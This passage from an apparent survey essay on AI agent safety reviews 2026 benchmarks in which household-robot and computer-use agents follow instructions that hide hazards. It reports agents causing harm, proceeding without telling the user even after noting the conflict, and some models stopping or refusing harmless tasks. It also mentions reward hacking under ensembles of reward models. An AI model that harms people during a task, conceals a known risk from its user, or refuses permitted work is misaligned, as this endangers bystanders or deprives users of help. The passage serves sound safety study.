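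*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more optimistic result for ensembles of reward models without systematic bias. The shortfall in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so quadrupling the number of models halves it. The paper adds that ensemble members often come from the same base model and may share its mistakes, in which case reward hacking remains.

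Language models' errors can overlap strongly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model reached 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, including about nine in ten of those the majority got wrong.

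This is a bigger problem for averaging than for caution, because an agent that only needs to know when to ask for help could treat disagreement from a single model as a warning. It might then ask too often, since the model that disagrees can also be wrong. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) describes a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers, by counting contradictions that several models have in common. The method misses shared errors that are consistent, because they produce no contradictions.

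### Hazards that the instructions leave out

Several 2026 benchmarks give agents ordinary instructions in situations where following them would cause harm. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang et al., 2026) presents 91 hazardous household scenes for a simulated robot arm, based on safety standards and insurance surveys. In 34 of them, only the image reveals the hazard. A robot might be told to turn on a stove or close a microwave with a cat in the door's path. These tasks cannot be finished safely, so the right response is to refuse. The agents could refuse at any point but could not ask questions.

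Chang and colleagues also showed each model the same scenes and instructions without giving it control of the robot, and asked whether following the instruction would be risky. The table gives results for seven of the twelve language-model agents. The last two columns cover only the scenes whose hazard is visible in the image alone.

| Agent | Called it risky when asked | Refused | Caused harm | Refused, image only | Caused harm, image only |
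|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 54.9% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 31.1% | 49.0% | 46.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% | 45.1% | 52.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 55.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% | 0.0% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% | 1.0% | 86.3% |

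In about half of the harmful episodes, the agent never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Claude Fable 5.2, by contrast, saw a danger in 68% of its harmful episodes and tried to work around it, for example by keeping the arm clear of a baby while putting medicine within the baby's reach. Across all twelve agents, 88% of safety refusals came before the arm had moved. Reminding the agents that the people and animals were living beings reduced the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

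A leading question could inflate the first column, because a model that called everything risky would score 100%. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) checked for this in a benchmark for agents that operate a computer. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page shows that the session is in a hot tub at 40 °C, and another shows that Mei is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Neither page is alarming by itself. Each of the 600 tasks also has a harmless version, in this case with the water at 32 °C, and a version in which the user states the conflict.

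When Zhou and colleagues showed two DeepSeek models the relevant pages and asked whether to proceed, the models answered "stop" for 90–97% of harmful tasks and only 9–15% of harmless ones, provided they could reason first. Without reasoning, the figures were 62–73% and 38–44%. With reasoning, the models could clearly tell the two apart, but they often failed to act on it:

| Agent | Did harm, conflict only on screen | Did harm, user stated the conflict | Completed the harmless task |
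|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max, no reasoning | 91.6% | 10.9% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, high reasoning | 47.3% | 1.6% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, high | 51.9% | 2.1% | 98.0% |
| Kimi K3, maximum | 37.8% | 3.4% | 97.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, high | 17.5% | 1.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low | 3.6% | 0.0% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, high | 0.2% | 0.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 0.0% | 0.0% | 78.4% |

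The GPT and Claude models had low rates partly because they did less. In 21% of the harmless tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped before finishing. At high reasoning effort, GPT-6.1 Sol usually ran out of steps, so its 0.2% rate is weak evidence that it is cautious.

With reasoning enabled, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash stopped and asked in 32% of harmful tasks, chose a safe alternative in 7%, and went ahead without telling the user in 50%. In at least 63% of the runs where it did harm, it had written down the conflict before confirming the booking. An instruction to check the screen for anything unsafe reduced the harm rate from 50% to 28%, a much smaller reduction than when the user stated the conflict.

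The agents often didn't open emails that the task didn't require them to read. When the warning was in a separate email, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash opened it in only 6% of runs and did harm in 93%. The newer 1017 version opened it in 48% of runs. It did harm in 14% of the runs where it opened the email and 88% of the runs where it didn't. Unlike an agent in the Tiger problem, which listens because it knows that one door hides a tiger, these agents had no particular reason to suspect that an unopened email mattered.

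In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested older models on 300 computer tasks. The instructions were harmless, but some tasks involved phishing pages or confidential files. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in 73% of tasks and most other agents in over 90%, counting a task as harmful if any of three runs went wrong. If the runs were independent, a 35% chance of harm in each would produce the 73% figure. As with the household robot, safety refusals mostly came in the first few steps.

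### Does pretraining supply the missing prior?

The digit agent had learned nothing about boots, and the plant-watering robot had no information about how cacti differ from other plants. A language model, however, is pretrained on text that covers pregnancy, hot tubs and curious cats. This pretraining could therefore supply a prior about what unfamiliar things might do, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to build into their Lavaland robot.

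The benchmarks give this idea some support. No user told the models that hot water could be dangerous for Mei, yet they recognised the problem when asked. Zhou and colleagues also replaced the safety limits in some tasks with budget limits, such as a maximum price for a tour. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, with reasoning, broke budget limits shown only on screen in 93% of runs, compared with 53% for the matching safety limits. So the agent was somewhat more careful about danger than about budgets, even without a specific warning, although this may be due to its safety training as well as its pretraining.

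Perception also limits how much of this knowledge an agent can use. *SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could correct kitchen hazards while doing another task, such as removing a phone from a sink before washing a knife. With a text description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of hazards when asked and corrected 60.1% when acting. With only images, it identified 52.5% and corrected 33.1%.

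Further training can also leave the knowledge unused. Chang and colleagues tested eight robot policies built on pretrained vision-language models but fine-tuned to output only movements. These policies can't refuse in words, so staying still counted as refusing. Seven of the eight never refused. Fine-tuning one of them, π0.5, on harmless demonstrations raised its rate of harm from 19.0% to 34.6%, because it became better at carrying out instructions, including dangerous ones.

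A more basic limit is that these hazards are missing from the instructions but already familiar to people. People have long known about hot stoves, medicines and phishing, and Chang and colleagues took their hazards from published safety standards. A language model that recognises these hazards shows that it can apply what people have written to a situation its instructions don't warn about. That ability would help with a car's first snowfall, since drivers have written a great deal about snow, but it might not help with a danger nobody has described. A predictor of human behaviour would have little relevant evidence in that case, and models trained on much the same text may all make the same mistake.
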